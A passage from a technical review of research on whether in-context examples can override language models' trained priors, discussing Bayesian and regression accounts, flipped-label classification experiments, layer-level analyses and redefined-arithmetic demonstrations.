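| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% | not defined |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% | -4.06 |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% | -3.15 |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% | -0.43 |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% | 1.13 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% | 1.60 |

The new rule took over gradually, with a threshold of around five examples, and had still not reached 90% at 16 examples. The first examples strengthened the wrong rule. With no examples, GPT-4 often asked what the symbol meant. One or two examples were enough to suggest something like addition, but not to establish that the rule also added one. A calculation with only two hypotheses would not predict this early strengthening, since an answer that is off by one should count against ordinary addition from the start.

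The evidence per example wasn't constant either. Each added example raised the log-odds by about 0.9 between one and two examples, 1.4 between two and four, 0.4 between four and eight, and only 0.06 between eight and 16. Some of that slowdown could come from averaging over easy and hard questions. The experiment skipped five, six and seven examples, so the answers to individual questions may have flipped abruptly at different points between four and eight.

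Lin and Lee's theory also implies that examples with random labels can help a model retrieve the right task at first, but that after enough of them the model should start to fit the random labels themselves. They found that errors eventually rose when they tested more than the 32 randomly labeled examples used in earlier work.

### In-context learning as regression

Other researchers start from the computation a transformer might perform. As Lin and Lee recount, several groups showed that a single attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, can carry out gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. On this view, the examples in the prompt act as a small training set. The weights stay fixed, but the activations (the numbers the network computes as it reads the prompt) have the same effect as adjusting the weights would. Much of the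 evidence comes from transformers trained on linear regression, where some proofs show that, under certain conditions, the trained transformer carries out gradient descent.

This view also predicts a gradual curve in most cases. The error of ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line with a penalty on large coefficients, normally falls in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of examples. If the labels contain no noise, however, six examples are generally enough to determine six unknown coefficients exactly, so the error can drop to almost zero at the sixth. That would be a sharp change, but its position depends on the number of unknowns, not on the strength of a prior.

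Suppose the log-odds start at -9.21, as in the earlier table, and each example moves them by one step of gradient descent on the usual training loss. With a step size of 1.1, each example adds 1.1 × (1 - p), where p is the current probability of the examples' answer. The increase is almost 1.1 when p is near 0 and shrinks as p rises. The probability passes 50% after nine examples, as it does in the Bayesian case with a ratio of 3, but it takes 18 examples to pass 90%, compared with 11 in the Bayesian case. Gradient descent would therefore produce a curve with a longer upper tail.

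The two views can be hard to separate in practice. Lin and Lee compared the ideal Bayesian predictor with ridge regression on problems with six input dimensions. The Bayesian predictor did better with few examples, and ridge regression did better with six or more. When the training tasks varied widely, the two performed almost equally. They differ most when the prior is informative and examples are scarce, which is also when most disputed overrides occur.

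### The belief dynamics model

The most direct attempt to fit the gradual account to real models is the belief dynamics model, which Bigelow and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It changes the simple calculation in two ways:

L = b + a × m + γ × N^(1-α)

N is the number of examples, b is the prior log-odds, and γ sets the scale of the evidence. The exponent makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues derive the exponent from earlier findings that a model's loss on the nth example falls roughly as 1/n^α towards a floor. Adding up those losses over N examples gives a total proportional to N^(1-α). Evidence grows in a straight line when α is 0, but when α is 0.5, a hundred examples supply only ten times as much evidence as one.

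The remaining term describes activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Bigelow and colleagues built each vector from the average difference in activations between two contrasting kinds of answer, and multiplied it by m before adding it. If the model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, adding the vector should change the log-odds by a × m whatever the prompt contains, as a change in the prior would.

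The exponent α changes one of the simple results, because a stronger prior now flattens the curve when the horizontal axis shows N. If α is 0.5, γ is 1, and there is no steering, a prior of -3 gives a threshold of nine examples and a width of about 26. A prior of -6 gives a threshold of 36 and a width of about 53. The width stays at 4.39/γ when the axis shows N^(1-α), so a test for parallel curves has to estimate α first.

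Bigelow and colleagues tested the model on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Most of their questions asked whether a statement was something the language model would say, and the examples consistently answered as a person with a particular outlook would. In one harmless set, that person believed that life has no meaning. The researchers used 25 numbers of examples from 0 to 128, with 100 random sequences for each condition, and fitted the four parameters to the averages.

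The researchers tested the formula by leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitting it to the rest, and predicting the missing results. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities, averaged over five sets of low-prior questions, was 0.98 for Llama, 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. Predicted and observed thresholds also correlated closely, at 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, needed far fewer examples, but the formula predicted its behaviour equally well.

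They ran two further checks. One used traits that the model was already likely to endorse, such as an interest in science or music. The correlation fell to 0.87, and in some cases the probabilities rose more sharply or levelled off earlier than the formula implied. The other used financial news sentences with the labels Positive, Neutral and Negative rotated, so that the model had to use the words against their ordinary meanings. This is a true override test, and the model needed many more examples than it did for the questions about outlook. The correlation was 0.96.

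These correlations are impressive for a formula with four parameters, but they don't establish that each override was smooth. Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on held-out steering strengths after fitting it to every number of examples at neighbouring strengths, so the test did not require predicting the effect of 100 examples from the effect of ten. They also fitted averages over 100 sequences, which could form a smooth S-shaped curve even if each sequence flipped abruptly at a different number of examples. They acknowledge that the formula describes averages better than raw data, and they did not compare it with a discontinuous alternative.

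The steering results are probably the better evidence. Steering changed the models' initial leaning while the examples stayed the same. Within a limited range, this leaning behaved roughly like an additive prior, and changing it moved the curves and their threshold left or right by a predictable amount. With very large steering vectors, answers drifted towards chance even after many examples, and steering had no clear effect on another small model, phi-4-mini.

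### Phases in a smooth equation

Bigelow and colleagues use "phases" for regions on a map of the model's behaviour. They plot the number of examples on one axis and steering strength on the other, and colour each point by the probability of following the examples. Most of the map falls into two regions, one where the prior wins and one where the examples do. The boundary between them is the line where L = 0:

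N* = [-(a × m + b) / γ]^(1/(1-α))

L changes smoothly across the line, but the regions look distinct because converting log-odds to probability compresses both ends of the scale. Deep inside a region, adding 1 to the log-odds might raise the probability from 0.1% to 0.27%, which is hard to see on the map. Near the edge, the same increase could raise it from 50% to 73%.

The exponent also makes the boundary sensitive to steering. With α at 0.5 and γ at 1, overcoming a prior deficit of 6 requires 36 examples. Steering that removes one unit of that deficit lowers the number to 25. At 30 examples, this small change would move the model across the boundary, raising the probability from 37% to 62%.

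A logarithmic axis also makes the change look more sudden. In the same illustration, raising the deficit from 3 to 6 doubles the distance between the 10% and 90% points, from about 26 examples to 53. But the 90% point is 42 times the 10% point for the weaker prior and less than five times for the stronger one, so the change looks much sharper for the stronger prior on a logarithmic axis. "Phase boundary" is a fair description of such a map, as long as readers take it to mean the line of even odds.

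### What happens with dozens or hundreds of examples

If evidence keeps accumulating, a model that ignores five examples might still follow fifty. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues used far more examples than earlier work in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) and found that performance kept improving. Bigelow and colleagues took their rotated-label test from that paper. However, de Wynter points out in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025) that the many-shot paper's main results came from a single model.

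De Wynter's own study tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of zeros or whether a path through a maze is valid, with 0 to 100 examples. The results include 1.89 million predictions per model. Average accuracy rose with the number of examples under every main prompting method and peaked at 50 to 100, well above the handful that people often treat as enough. The gains were largest for prompts that contained only examples, without a task description.

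Some of that improvement had little to do with the rules. On a maze task with two possible answers, the average score was 9% with two examples and no description, and 77% with 100 examples. Guessing would get about half right, so most of the failures with two examples must have been answers in the wrong format, which de Wynter counted as errors. The early part of such a curve can therefore reflect a model learning the answer format before it learns which answers are correct.

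In another test, de Wynter replaced the task description with random words. Accuracy started low, sometimes at zero, but with enough examples it came close to the accuracy achieved with a real description. He explains this with a product of probabilities in which the description contributes one fixed factor and each example adds another factor, so the description matters less as examples accumulate. The prior in the Bayesian calculation is also fixed, and accumulating evidence eventually outweighs it.

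De Wynter's study is weaker evidence about overrides than its size suggests. He chose artificial symbols so that the models could not rely on what they already knew, which left them no strong contrary prior to overcome. He also averaged results over tasks and models, which would hide a jump in a single task or model. The results do support the premise that later examples can continue to matter.

### Objections to the Bayesian reading

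The most obvious problem for the theory is the order of the examples. The theory adds up the evidence from each example, so if the examples are independent, shuffling them should not change the answer. De Wynter found only small differences when he shuffled the same examples, but he cites several studies, including that of Agarwal and colleagues, in which order mattered. His own tasks involved little prior knowledge, so his result may not hold when examples have to override what the model learned in training. A Bayesian could reply that some hypotheses depend on order, for instance that the rule changes partway through the prompt. Allowing such hypotheses would preserve the general theory but sacrifice the simple formula and its sharp predictions.

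The exponent α in the belief dynamics model is also difficult to justify. If the examples are independent and equally informative, Bayes' rule requires their total evidence to grow linearly with the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues use α to model slower growth because earlier measurements showed it. Later examples might add less evidence because they partly repeat earlier ones, but then α should depend on how varied the examples are. Comparing a prompt of near-duplicates with a prompt of diverse examples could test this. Without such a test, α describes how the models behave but leaves the cause open.

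A third objection is that examples sometimes seem unable to fully override training, however many are given. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared normal labels with flipped ones in several large open models. Accuracy on flipped labels rose well above chance, but confidence in those answers stayed much lower than in normal ones, even with as many examples as the prompt could hold. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting with examples alone worked badly on a navigation task with Yes and No swapped, while fine-tuning worked much better.

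In the simplest Bayesian sum, the log-odds grow without limit, so a permanent plateau is evidence against it. The more flexible versions can explain a plateau. In the formula of Arora and colleagues, it would mean that the model identifies the flipped rule but applies it imperfectly. In the belief dynamics model, a high α could make growth so slow that it looks like a plateau. At α = 0.9, going from 10 examples to 100 increases the total evidence by only 26%. The two explanations differ because a true ceiling would still hold at 1,000 examples, while slow growth would eventually pass it.

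Different models may also use different methods. Arora and colleagues cite several studies in which the algorithm behind in-context learning varied with the task, the size of the model and the stage of training. A Bayesian formula might therefore fit the average curve well even if no model computes anything like Bayes' rule. This has limited bearing on whether an override must be sudden, because the argument that it need not be rests on the shape of the curve.

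## Testing with reversed and meaningless labels

Most controlled tests of whether examples can override training use text classification. The prompt contains a few labelled sentences, and the model has to label a new one. Sentiment is a popular task because models learn in training what "positive" and "negative" mean. An experimenter can therefore swap these labels, or replace them with meaningless ones, without changing the sentences.

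### One prompt with different labels

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with snippets of film reviews. In the table below, adapted from the paper's prompt, the first two reviews are the examples and the last is the new case.

| Review | Correct labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
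| contains no wit | Negative | coin toss | Positive | Foo |
| very good viewing | Positive | coin toss | Negative | Bar |
| a smile on your face (new case) | Positive | no rule to follow | Negative if the examples win, Positive if the prior wins | Bar if the model learns the mapping |

Random labels test whether the model uses the pairing of reviews with labels at all. They destroy that pairing but keep the kind of text, the set of possible labels and the format. This design can't show an override, because random labels contain no rule that the model could follow instead of what it learned in training.

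Flipped labels follow a rule that contradicts the model's prior. With unrelated labels, such as "foo" and "bar", the model must still learn a rule from the examples, but the labels' meanings don't conflict with it. A model that succeeds with unrelated labels but fails with flipped ones can learn a mapping but can't override what the words mean. If it fails with both, it may just be bad at using labels.

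Researchers usually score the new cases by their original labels, even when the examples are flipped. Suppose a model labels 90% of reviews correctly in an ordinary prompt. With flipped examples, it still scores 90% if it ignores them, about 50% if it guesses, and 10% if it judges each review as well as before and then swaps the label. On a balanced test with two labels, a score clearly below 50% is therefore a sign of override. The score also gives a rough estimate of how often override happens. If the model follows the flipped rule in a fraction q of cases, its accuracy is 0.9 - 0.8q, which reaches 50% when q is one half.

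### Why random labels seemed not to matter

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that it hardly mattered whether the labels were correct. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, having each predict the label from the text and, separately, the text from the label. With 16 examples, random labels lowered scores by no more than about 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Replacing the labels with random English words had a larger effect, lowering scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels from text. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the model which labels are available, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer.

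One of their own results did not fit. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong, though it still did better than with no examples.

Random labels are also a weak test of whether a model uses labels. On the gradual account, a correct label is evidence for the ordinary rule and a wrong one is evidence against it. With two classes, random labels are right about half the time, so the evidence roughly cancels and the model falls back on its prior. Accuracy could then stay almost the same even if the model weighed every label. The cancellation is rarely exact, since among 16 random labels the numbers of right and wrong ones typically differ by three or four. Random labels should therefore reduce accuracy mainly in models that draw a lot of evidence from each example, because those models would make errors on prompts where wrong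 labels clearly outnumber right ones.

Later work supports this. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth tested LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks. They recorded the probability of each label and whether the top answer was right. They also tested every number of examples that would fit in the prompt. This took little compute because a model assigns probabilities to each token as it reads, so one long prompt gives a prediction at every example.

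Random labels made predictions worse in almost every case where the model could do the task. The largest model, LLaMa-2-70B, got worse on all nine tasks. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review snippets, its average log-probability for the correct label fell by 0.51, which is like multiplying the probability by 0.6. For Falcon-7B the fall was 0.20, a factor of about 0.8. Accuracy often changed much less than confidence did. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues missed the effect because they measured only accuracy, mostly stopped at 16 examples and tested only one model above 20 billion parameters.

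In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested more directly whether correct and false labels cancel. They gave GPT-J 40 examples and averaged its accuracy over a range of classification tasks. Consistently false labels lowered accuracy by 28 points compared with correct ones. Random labels lowered it by 15 points, and a half-and-half mixture of correct and false labels by 12. The last two losses are close to half of 28, as expected if correct and false labels push the answer in opposite directions.

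### Flipped labels and the effect of scale

Wei and colleagues ran the best-known test of flipped labels. They used prompts with 16 examples per class, or 32 for a two-label task, that marked each text "Input" and each label "Output" without naming the task. They flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all.

The largest models followed the flipped labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. If it judged the texts equally well in both conditions, it followed the flipped rule in about 84% of cases. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Smaller models' accuracy changed little and often stayed above 50%. GPT-3's accuracy fell roughly to chance but not clearly below it, even at 175 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a label's meaning emerges with scale,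 which is surprising because larger models presumably have stronger priors.

The gradual account implies that larger models learn enough extra from each example to outweigh their stronger prior. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports the same pattern in other model families, using 16 examples and both base and chat models. It describes the effect as a weakness because larger models are more easily swayed by noise. Whether it is a weakness depends on whether the user meant to flip the labels.

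Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, had mixed effects. Flan-PaLM, the tuned version of PaLM, was more accurate than PaLM with the labels foo and bar, by 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters. But no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance with flipped labels. The tuning examples used natural labels, so they probably taught the models both to use labels and to trust their meanings. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) supports this explanation. Fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored much of the ability to follow flipped labels, although the training included none.

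These results say little about whether an override is abrupt as examples accumulate, because Wei and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed in the flipped test. What they varied was the share of flipped labels, f. On the gradual account, each flipped example adds e to the log-odds of the flipped rule and each ordinary one subtracts e, so with 32 examples

L = L(0) + 32e(2f - 1)

The model reaches even odds of following the flipped labels when f = 1/2 + k50/64. A model that needs eight flipped examples to reach even odds would do so when about 63% of the labels are flipped. A model that needs 32 would do so only when all of them are flipped.

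This suggests another reading of the GPT-3 result. Wei and colleagues group even the 175-billion-parameter model with the small ones because it only reached chance. But a model would also perform at chance if 32 examples had brought it exactly to its threshold, in which case 64 might have produced an override. Or the flipped labels may have merely confused it.

A general inability to learn from the examples is a less likely explanation, because the same GPT-3 model learned abstract labels well in the tests by Pan and colleagues. The meanings of the words "positive" and "negative" seem to have held it back. Wei and colleagues saw a similar gap in a smaller OpenAI model, text-curie-001. On SST-2, its accuracy in following the examples was 74 points higher with the labels "foo" and "bar" than with flipped labels.

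Results also depend on how difficult the task is. Pan and colleagues found that, with abstract labels, adding examples or parameters helped more in sentiment analysis than in natural language inference, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. When Wei and colleagues tested inference with the labels foo and bar, the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM stayed near chance, while the 540-billion version did well. A model's failure with flipped labels on such a task may therefore reflect the task's difficulty more than the strength of the prior.

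### Whether the prior ever gives way completely

Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that large models override their priors and small ones do not. They point to the gap in confidence that remained even when their models followed the flipped labels. The two teams disagree partly because they define an override differently. Wei and colleagues count an override when the model usually gives the flipped answer, while Kossen and colleagues also require that the prior stop affecting the model's confidence. By the definition used in this report, both teams observed overrides.

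Model size affected the remaining uncertainty differently across tasks. Kossen and colleagues measured this uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when every label is equally likely. On SST-2, flipping the labels added 0.52 to the entropy in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa-2, 0.48 at 13 billion and 0.17 at 70 billion, which fits the claim that larger models more readily override what they learned in training. On AG News, a set of news articles with four topics, the added entropy rose from 0.75 to 1.00 over the same range of sizes.

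The models learned the unrelated labels A and B more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones, as expected if label meaning works like a prior. It made no difference which letter stood for "positive". An instruction explaining the flip helped at first, but made little difference once the prompt contained enough examples.

Another of their experiments is relevant to UCCT's prediction of hysteresis. Some prompts began with ordinary labels and then changed to flipped ones, while others did the reverse. After equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples, a model with hysteresis should still favour the rule that came first. In almost every case, the models favoured the more recent rule. A strong preference for recent examples could hide some hysteresis, but the result does not support UCCT's prediction.

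It also adds to the evidence that order matters, which the simplest gradual formula does not allow. Yet recency might explain why confidence levels off. Suppose each example adds 0.3 to the log-odds of its label when it is next to the new case, and loses 10% of its weight with every example that follows. The total then can't exceed 3, however long the prompt is. If the prior contributes 2.2 in favor of the ordinary labels, flipped labels level off at log-odds of 0.8, or 69%, while ordinary labels level off at 5.2, or more than 99%. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a smooth process can have a true ceiling and can produce the same pattern, in which flipped answers win without ever becoming as certain as ordinary ones.

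### An override rate of exactly zero

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) reached the much more negative conclusion that a few examples can't change what a label means to models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. He tested eight open models in this range on eight classification tasks, with one, two, four and eight examples, and his "semantic override rate" was exactly zero for every model and task. He concludes that users who need unusual labels should turn to fine-tuning or other methods.

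The zero comes from how Krishna Kumar defines the measure, which counts an answer only if it matches both the text's true label and the label that the flipped examples call for. These labels always differ (for a positive review, the flipped examples call for "negative"), so a model would score zero whether it followed the flipped rule perfectly or ignored it. Elsewhere he describes the measure as correctness under the flipped meanings, which would be a sensible test, but his formula computes something else.

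We can still answer the question from his detailed results. For a two-label task, the share of answers that match the flipped label is 100% minus the accuracy he reports, because he leaves out answers that match neither label. The table gives this share for SST-2, and its last column gives the ordinary error rate with eight correctly labelled examples.

| Model | No examples | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped | 8 correct |
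|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.5% | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 9.6% | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.2% | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 10.4% | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 5.9% | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 9.3% |
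| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 51.1% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 26.5% | 33.1% | 15.8% |

With eight flipped examples, the base Llama model gave the flipped answer in most cases. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, it did so 58.9% of the time. The examples partly overrode the model's training, so an override rate of zero is inaccurate. Scoring therefore explains the most striking part of the disagreement with Wei and colleagues.

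The number of examples explains much of the rest. Krishna Kumar stopped at eight, when most of the curves were still rising, while Wei and colleagues used 32. In the tuned Llama model, the log-odds of the flipped answer rose from -2.2 with no examples to 0.1 with eight, or about 0.3 per example. At that rate, the probability of the flipped answer would pass 90% at around 15 examples, although recency or a ceiling could slow the rise. The flipped financial-sentiment test by Bigelow and colleagues also took many examples.

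Model size only partly explains whether a model follows flipped labels. Within the Gemma family, the 4-billion-parameter model resisted them more than either the 1-billion or the 12-billion one. The base Llama model switched most of its answers with eight flipped examples, while the smallest PaLM, which has about as many parameters, changed little with 32. Newer small models train on far more text, so results from 2023 probably don't predict well what models of the same size can do today. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 billion to 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped tasks from examples. It tested whether examples improved performance on the flipped labels, which is a lower standard than overriding the prior in most cases.

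Two other features of Krishna Kumar's experiment made it harder for the examples to override what the models had learned in training. Each prompt began with an instruction to classify the sentiment as POS or NEG, which restates the ordinary label meanings that the examples contradict. Wei and colleagues gave no such instruction. Six of Krishna Kumar's eight models were also instruction-tuned, which Wei and colleagues had found makes models more resistant to flipped labels. The difference between the two Llama models in the table is consistent with this finding.

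His other tasks show that low accuracy alone doesn't prove an override. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, Llama-3.2-3B scored 33.5% with one flipped example, well below chance, but it scored almost the same, 33.6%, with one correct example. It was probably giving nearly every pair the same label in an unbalanced test set. On a two-label task, the effect of flipping has to be measured against accuracy with correctly labelled examples.

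With more than two labels, a model can give an answer that is neither the true label nor the one the examples call for. On AG News, Krishna Kumar shifted each of four topics to the next label. With eight examples, the tuned Llama model gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the shifted label 20.8% of the time, which is below chance. More than a third of its answers were neither. The examples had disrupted the model's use of the true labels without getting it to adopt the shifted ones. This fits his general description of the failures as incoherent.

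The results for sentiment are less clear. The averages in the table seem to change gradually as the number of examples increases, but they could mask abrupt switches in individual prompts, as could the averages behind the belief dynamics model.

### What happens inside the model

Halawi and colleagues examined the layers of models as they processed false labels. A transformer passes its intermediate results through a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's result is converted into a prediction. The researchers also converted the earlier layers' results, a method known as the logit lens, to see which label the model would choose if it stopped there. They tested 11 models on 14 datasets and shifted the labels consistently within each prompt, so that every text of one class had the same false label.

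In the early layers, correct and false examples led to similar accuracy. Past a certain depth, accuracy kept improving with correct examples but fell with false ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. On all but one dataset, stopping after layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole model.

They then tried to find the cause by switching off parts of the network. With false labels, GPT-J's average accuracy was 37.4%. Switching off the later layers' attention heads, which carry information between tokens, raised it to 47.6%. Switching off the feed-forward networks, the other main component of those layers, raised it only to 38.0%. The important heads attended to earlier examples of the same class as the new text and raised the probability of those examples' labels. If earlier vegetables had the label "sport", for example, these heads made "sport"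 more likely for a beet. Switching off five of them, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the gap between correct and false examples on average. Switching off five random heads had little effect.

Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model knows the right answer and imitates the wrong one. A more cautious reading is that the ordinary answer forms first and the examples influence the output later. The ordinary answer seems to depend on what the labels mean. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with A and B on SST-2, the early layers no longer beat chance when given false examples.

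The copying heads also make flipped-label results harder to interpret. In a two-label task, the correct flipped answer nearly always appears in the prompt. A model can find it by recognising the class of the new text and copying the label from similar examples, without representing a rule such as "swap the labels". The model still has to classify the texts correctly, so this takes more than repeating the last answer, but it is a narrower skill than applying a new rule to produce an answer that is not in the prompt.

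Halawi and colleagues call the depth where the curves separate the "critical layer". This concerns depth within the network, not the number of examples, so it is not evidence for the kind of phase transition UCCT describes. As they added examples, the gap between correct and false labels tended to widen. In tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J's tendency to choose the shifted label rose steadily and had doubled by 40 examples.

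### Tests on newer models

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) comes closest to measuring the prior and the evidence separately. It tested base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters from three families, using 12 examples per prompt. It ran each prompt twice, once with natural labels such as "animal" and "food" and once with the two words swapped. The margin is the log-probability of the label that the examples support minus that of the other label, which for two labels equals the log-odds. If R is the pull of the examples and P is the pull of the label meanings, the margin is R + P with natural labels and R - P with swapped ones.

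The two margins give an R of about 2.7 to 2.9 and a P of about 2.2 to 2.7. These nearly cancel, which explains why the models ended up close to even odds with flipped labels. If every example counted equally, each would contribute a little over 0.2, and the threshold would be roughly 9 to 12 examples. On this account, a model that appears unable to flip its labels may need only a few more examples.

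Any two margins can be split in this way, so the split doesn't prove that prior and evidence add. A stronger test would check whether P stays the same as the number of examples changes. Other results in the same paper suggest that the two parts are not fully independent. Switching off a set of feed-forward networks reduced the margin by 3.8 units with natural labels but only 1.1 with arbitrary symbols, so meaningful labels seem to engage extra parts of the network. Removing certain late attention heads shifted the margin toward the flipped labels by 0.4 in two of the three models, so late heads can hinder an override as well as help produce it.

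All of these experiments used models that answer immediately. A limited search found no flipped-label test on a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, though one may exist. The results could be quite different, because a reasoning model might detect that the labels are swapped, write this down and apply the rule to every new case. Its answers could then change abruptly from one run to the next, depending on whether it detected the swap, even if the chance of detecting it rose smoothly with the number of examples.

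## Testing with redefined arithmetic

Arithmetic tests can use problems whose answers don't appear in the prompt, so the model can't copy them as it nearly always could with a flipped label. An experimenter can also list the rules that fit the examples and calculate the answer each rule gives for a new problem. UCCT's best-controlled evidence about overrides comes from demonstrations of this kind.

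### The two-example prompts

Chang and colleagues ran the first version of this test in 2025 on GPT-4o, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek. With no examples, all four answered "2 - 3 = ?" with -1. Given the examples "2 - 3 = 5" and "7 - 4 = 11", all four answered "15 - 8 = ?" with 23.

Chang's 2026 paper uses different numbers and older models, and it adds a control in which a new symbol, ⊙, replaces the minus sign.

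| Prompt | GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude-3-Opus, Gemini-1.5-Pro | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| What is 8 minus 3? | 5 | 5 |
| 7 - 4 = 11; 5 - 2 = 7; 8 - 3 = ? | 11 | 5 |
| 7 ⊙ 4 = 11; 5 ⊙ 2 = 7; 8 ⊙ 3 = ? | 11 | 11 |

Chang gives one answer per model for each prompt, which is very little data. If each of the four stronger models followed the examples only half the time, all four would still follow them in about 6% of such experiments. GPT-3.5 also doesn't always fail. Chang reports that on a larger set of redefined operators, it followed the examples about a third of the time when given two.

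Chang reports the same general pattern when examples redefine "and" as "or", red as blue, or the conversion from metres to feet, but gives no figures for these cases. Redefining "and" is similar to redefining an arithmetic operation because both operations are familiar. "And" and "or" give different results only when one input is true and the other false, so only examples with such inputs can show the change.

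### What the new symbol shows

The second and third prompts in the table differ only in their symbol, yet GPT-3.5 answered 5 with the minus sign and 11 with ⊙. It could evidently add 8 and 3, and two examples were enough to make it do so, except when the minus sign's usual meaning interfered. This comparison is the arithmetic counterpart of contrasting flipped labels with "foo" and "bar", and it is the best-designed part of the demonstration.

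GPT-3.5 might have copied the 11 from the first example instead of adding. But the minus-sign prompt also contained that 11, so copying alone can't explain why the two answers differed.

Both theories can explain the control. On the gradual account, addition starts with a large deficit when the symbol is a minus sign and a much smaller one when the symbol is new. In 2026, Chang attributed the difference to mismatch, which is low for ⊙ because the symbol has no competing meaning. But in 2025, Chang and colleagues had described mismatch as minimal in the minus-sign prompt, reasoning that the examples clearly demonstrated addition. "Mismatch" therefore meant how badly the rule fitted the examples in 2025, but how far the rule conflicted with the prior in 2026. Only the 2026 meaning can account for the control, because addition fits the examples equally well with either symbol.

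Chang ran the control only with two examples in the prompt, so it shows the direction of the old meaning's effect but not its size. Repeating it with different numbers of examples could measure the size. If a model reached even odds after one example with ⊙ but needed four with the minus sign, the old meaning would have raised the number of examples needed by three.

Using a symbol with no old meaning does not make every rule easy to learn, either. In the experiment by Lin and Lee described earlier, GPT-4 needed about five examples of an unfamiliar symbol, "(?)", before it usually gave the sum plus one. The symbol had no established meaning, but ordinary addition was a strong alternative. With ⊙, the examples supported addition itself, so the new-symbol test was probably easy partly because it used addition.

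### Why the models answered 11

Addition is only one of many rules that fit "7 - 4 = 11" and "5 - 2 = 7". If *a* is the first number and *b* the second, 2*a* - 3 and 2*b* + 3 also fit both examples. For 8 - 3, they would give 13 and 9, respectively.

These alternatives exist because the first number is 3 more than the second in both examples. Any rule of the form

*a* + *b* + *t*(*a* - *b* - 3)

therefore fits, whatever the value of *t*, since the part in brackets is zero both times. For 8 - 3 this formula gives 11 + 2*t*. Setting *t* to -3 gives the rule -2*a* + 4*b* + 9, which fits both examples perfectly and returns the ordinary answer, 5. GPT-3.5 almost certainly didn't use that rule, but the examples alone can't exclude it.

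The examples do exclude ordinary subtraction and any other rule that uses only the difference between the two numbers, because that difference is 3 in both examples but the results are 11 and 7. The choice among the remaining rules depends on the model's prior. Under Bayes' rule, two rules that fit the examples perfectly have the same likelihood, so the examples don't change their relative odds. If addition was a thousand times more probable than 2*a* - 3 under the prior, it should still be so afterwards. The flip to 11 therefore overrides the meaning of the minus sign that the model learned in training, but it also relies on the familiarity of addition, which comes from the same training.

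The 2025 examples are somewhat better. "2 - 3 = 5" rules out both 2*a* - 3 and 2*b* + 3, and the answer 23 does not appear in the prompt. The rule 6*b* - 13 still fits, and would give 35 for 15 - 8. Two examples cannot determine a rule that has two coefficients and a constant. Adding "9 - 1 = 10" to either pair would leave addition as the only rule of this kind that fits.

But a third example would not make the demonstration a test of task learning, because the model already learned addition in training. We can therefore conclude little from the result about rules it did not learn there.

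The zero-shot question raises a different problem, because Chang asks it in words ("What is 8 minus 3?") and then tests the model with the symbol. This matters little for the baseline, since models of this kind would surely also answer 5 to "8 - 3 = ?". But the change of wording makes it unclear what the examples changed. Chang describes the prior as arithmetic subtraction, yet a model could read "-" as plus throughout the prompt and still say that 8 minus 3 is 5 when asked in words. In that case, the examples would have changed only how the model reads the symbol, and its prior about subtraction would be intact.

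### When two rules fit equally well

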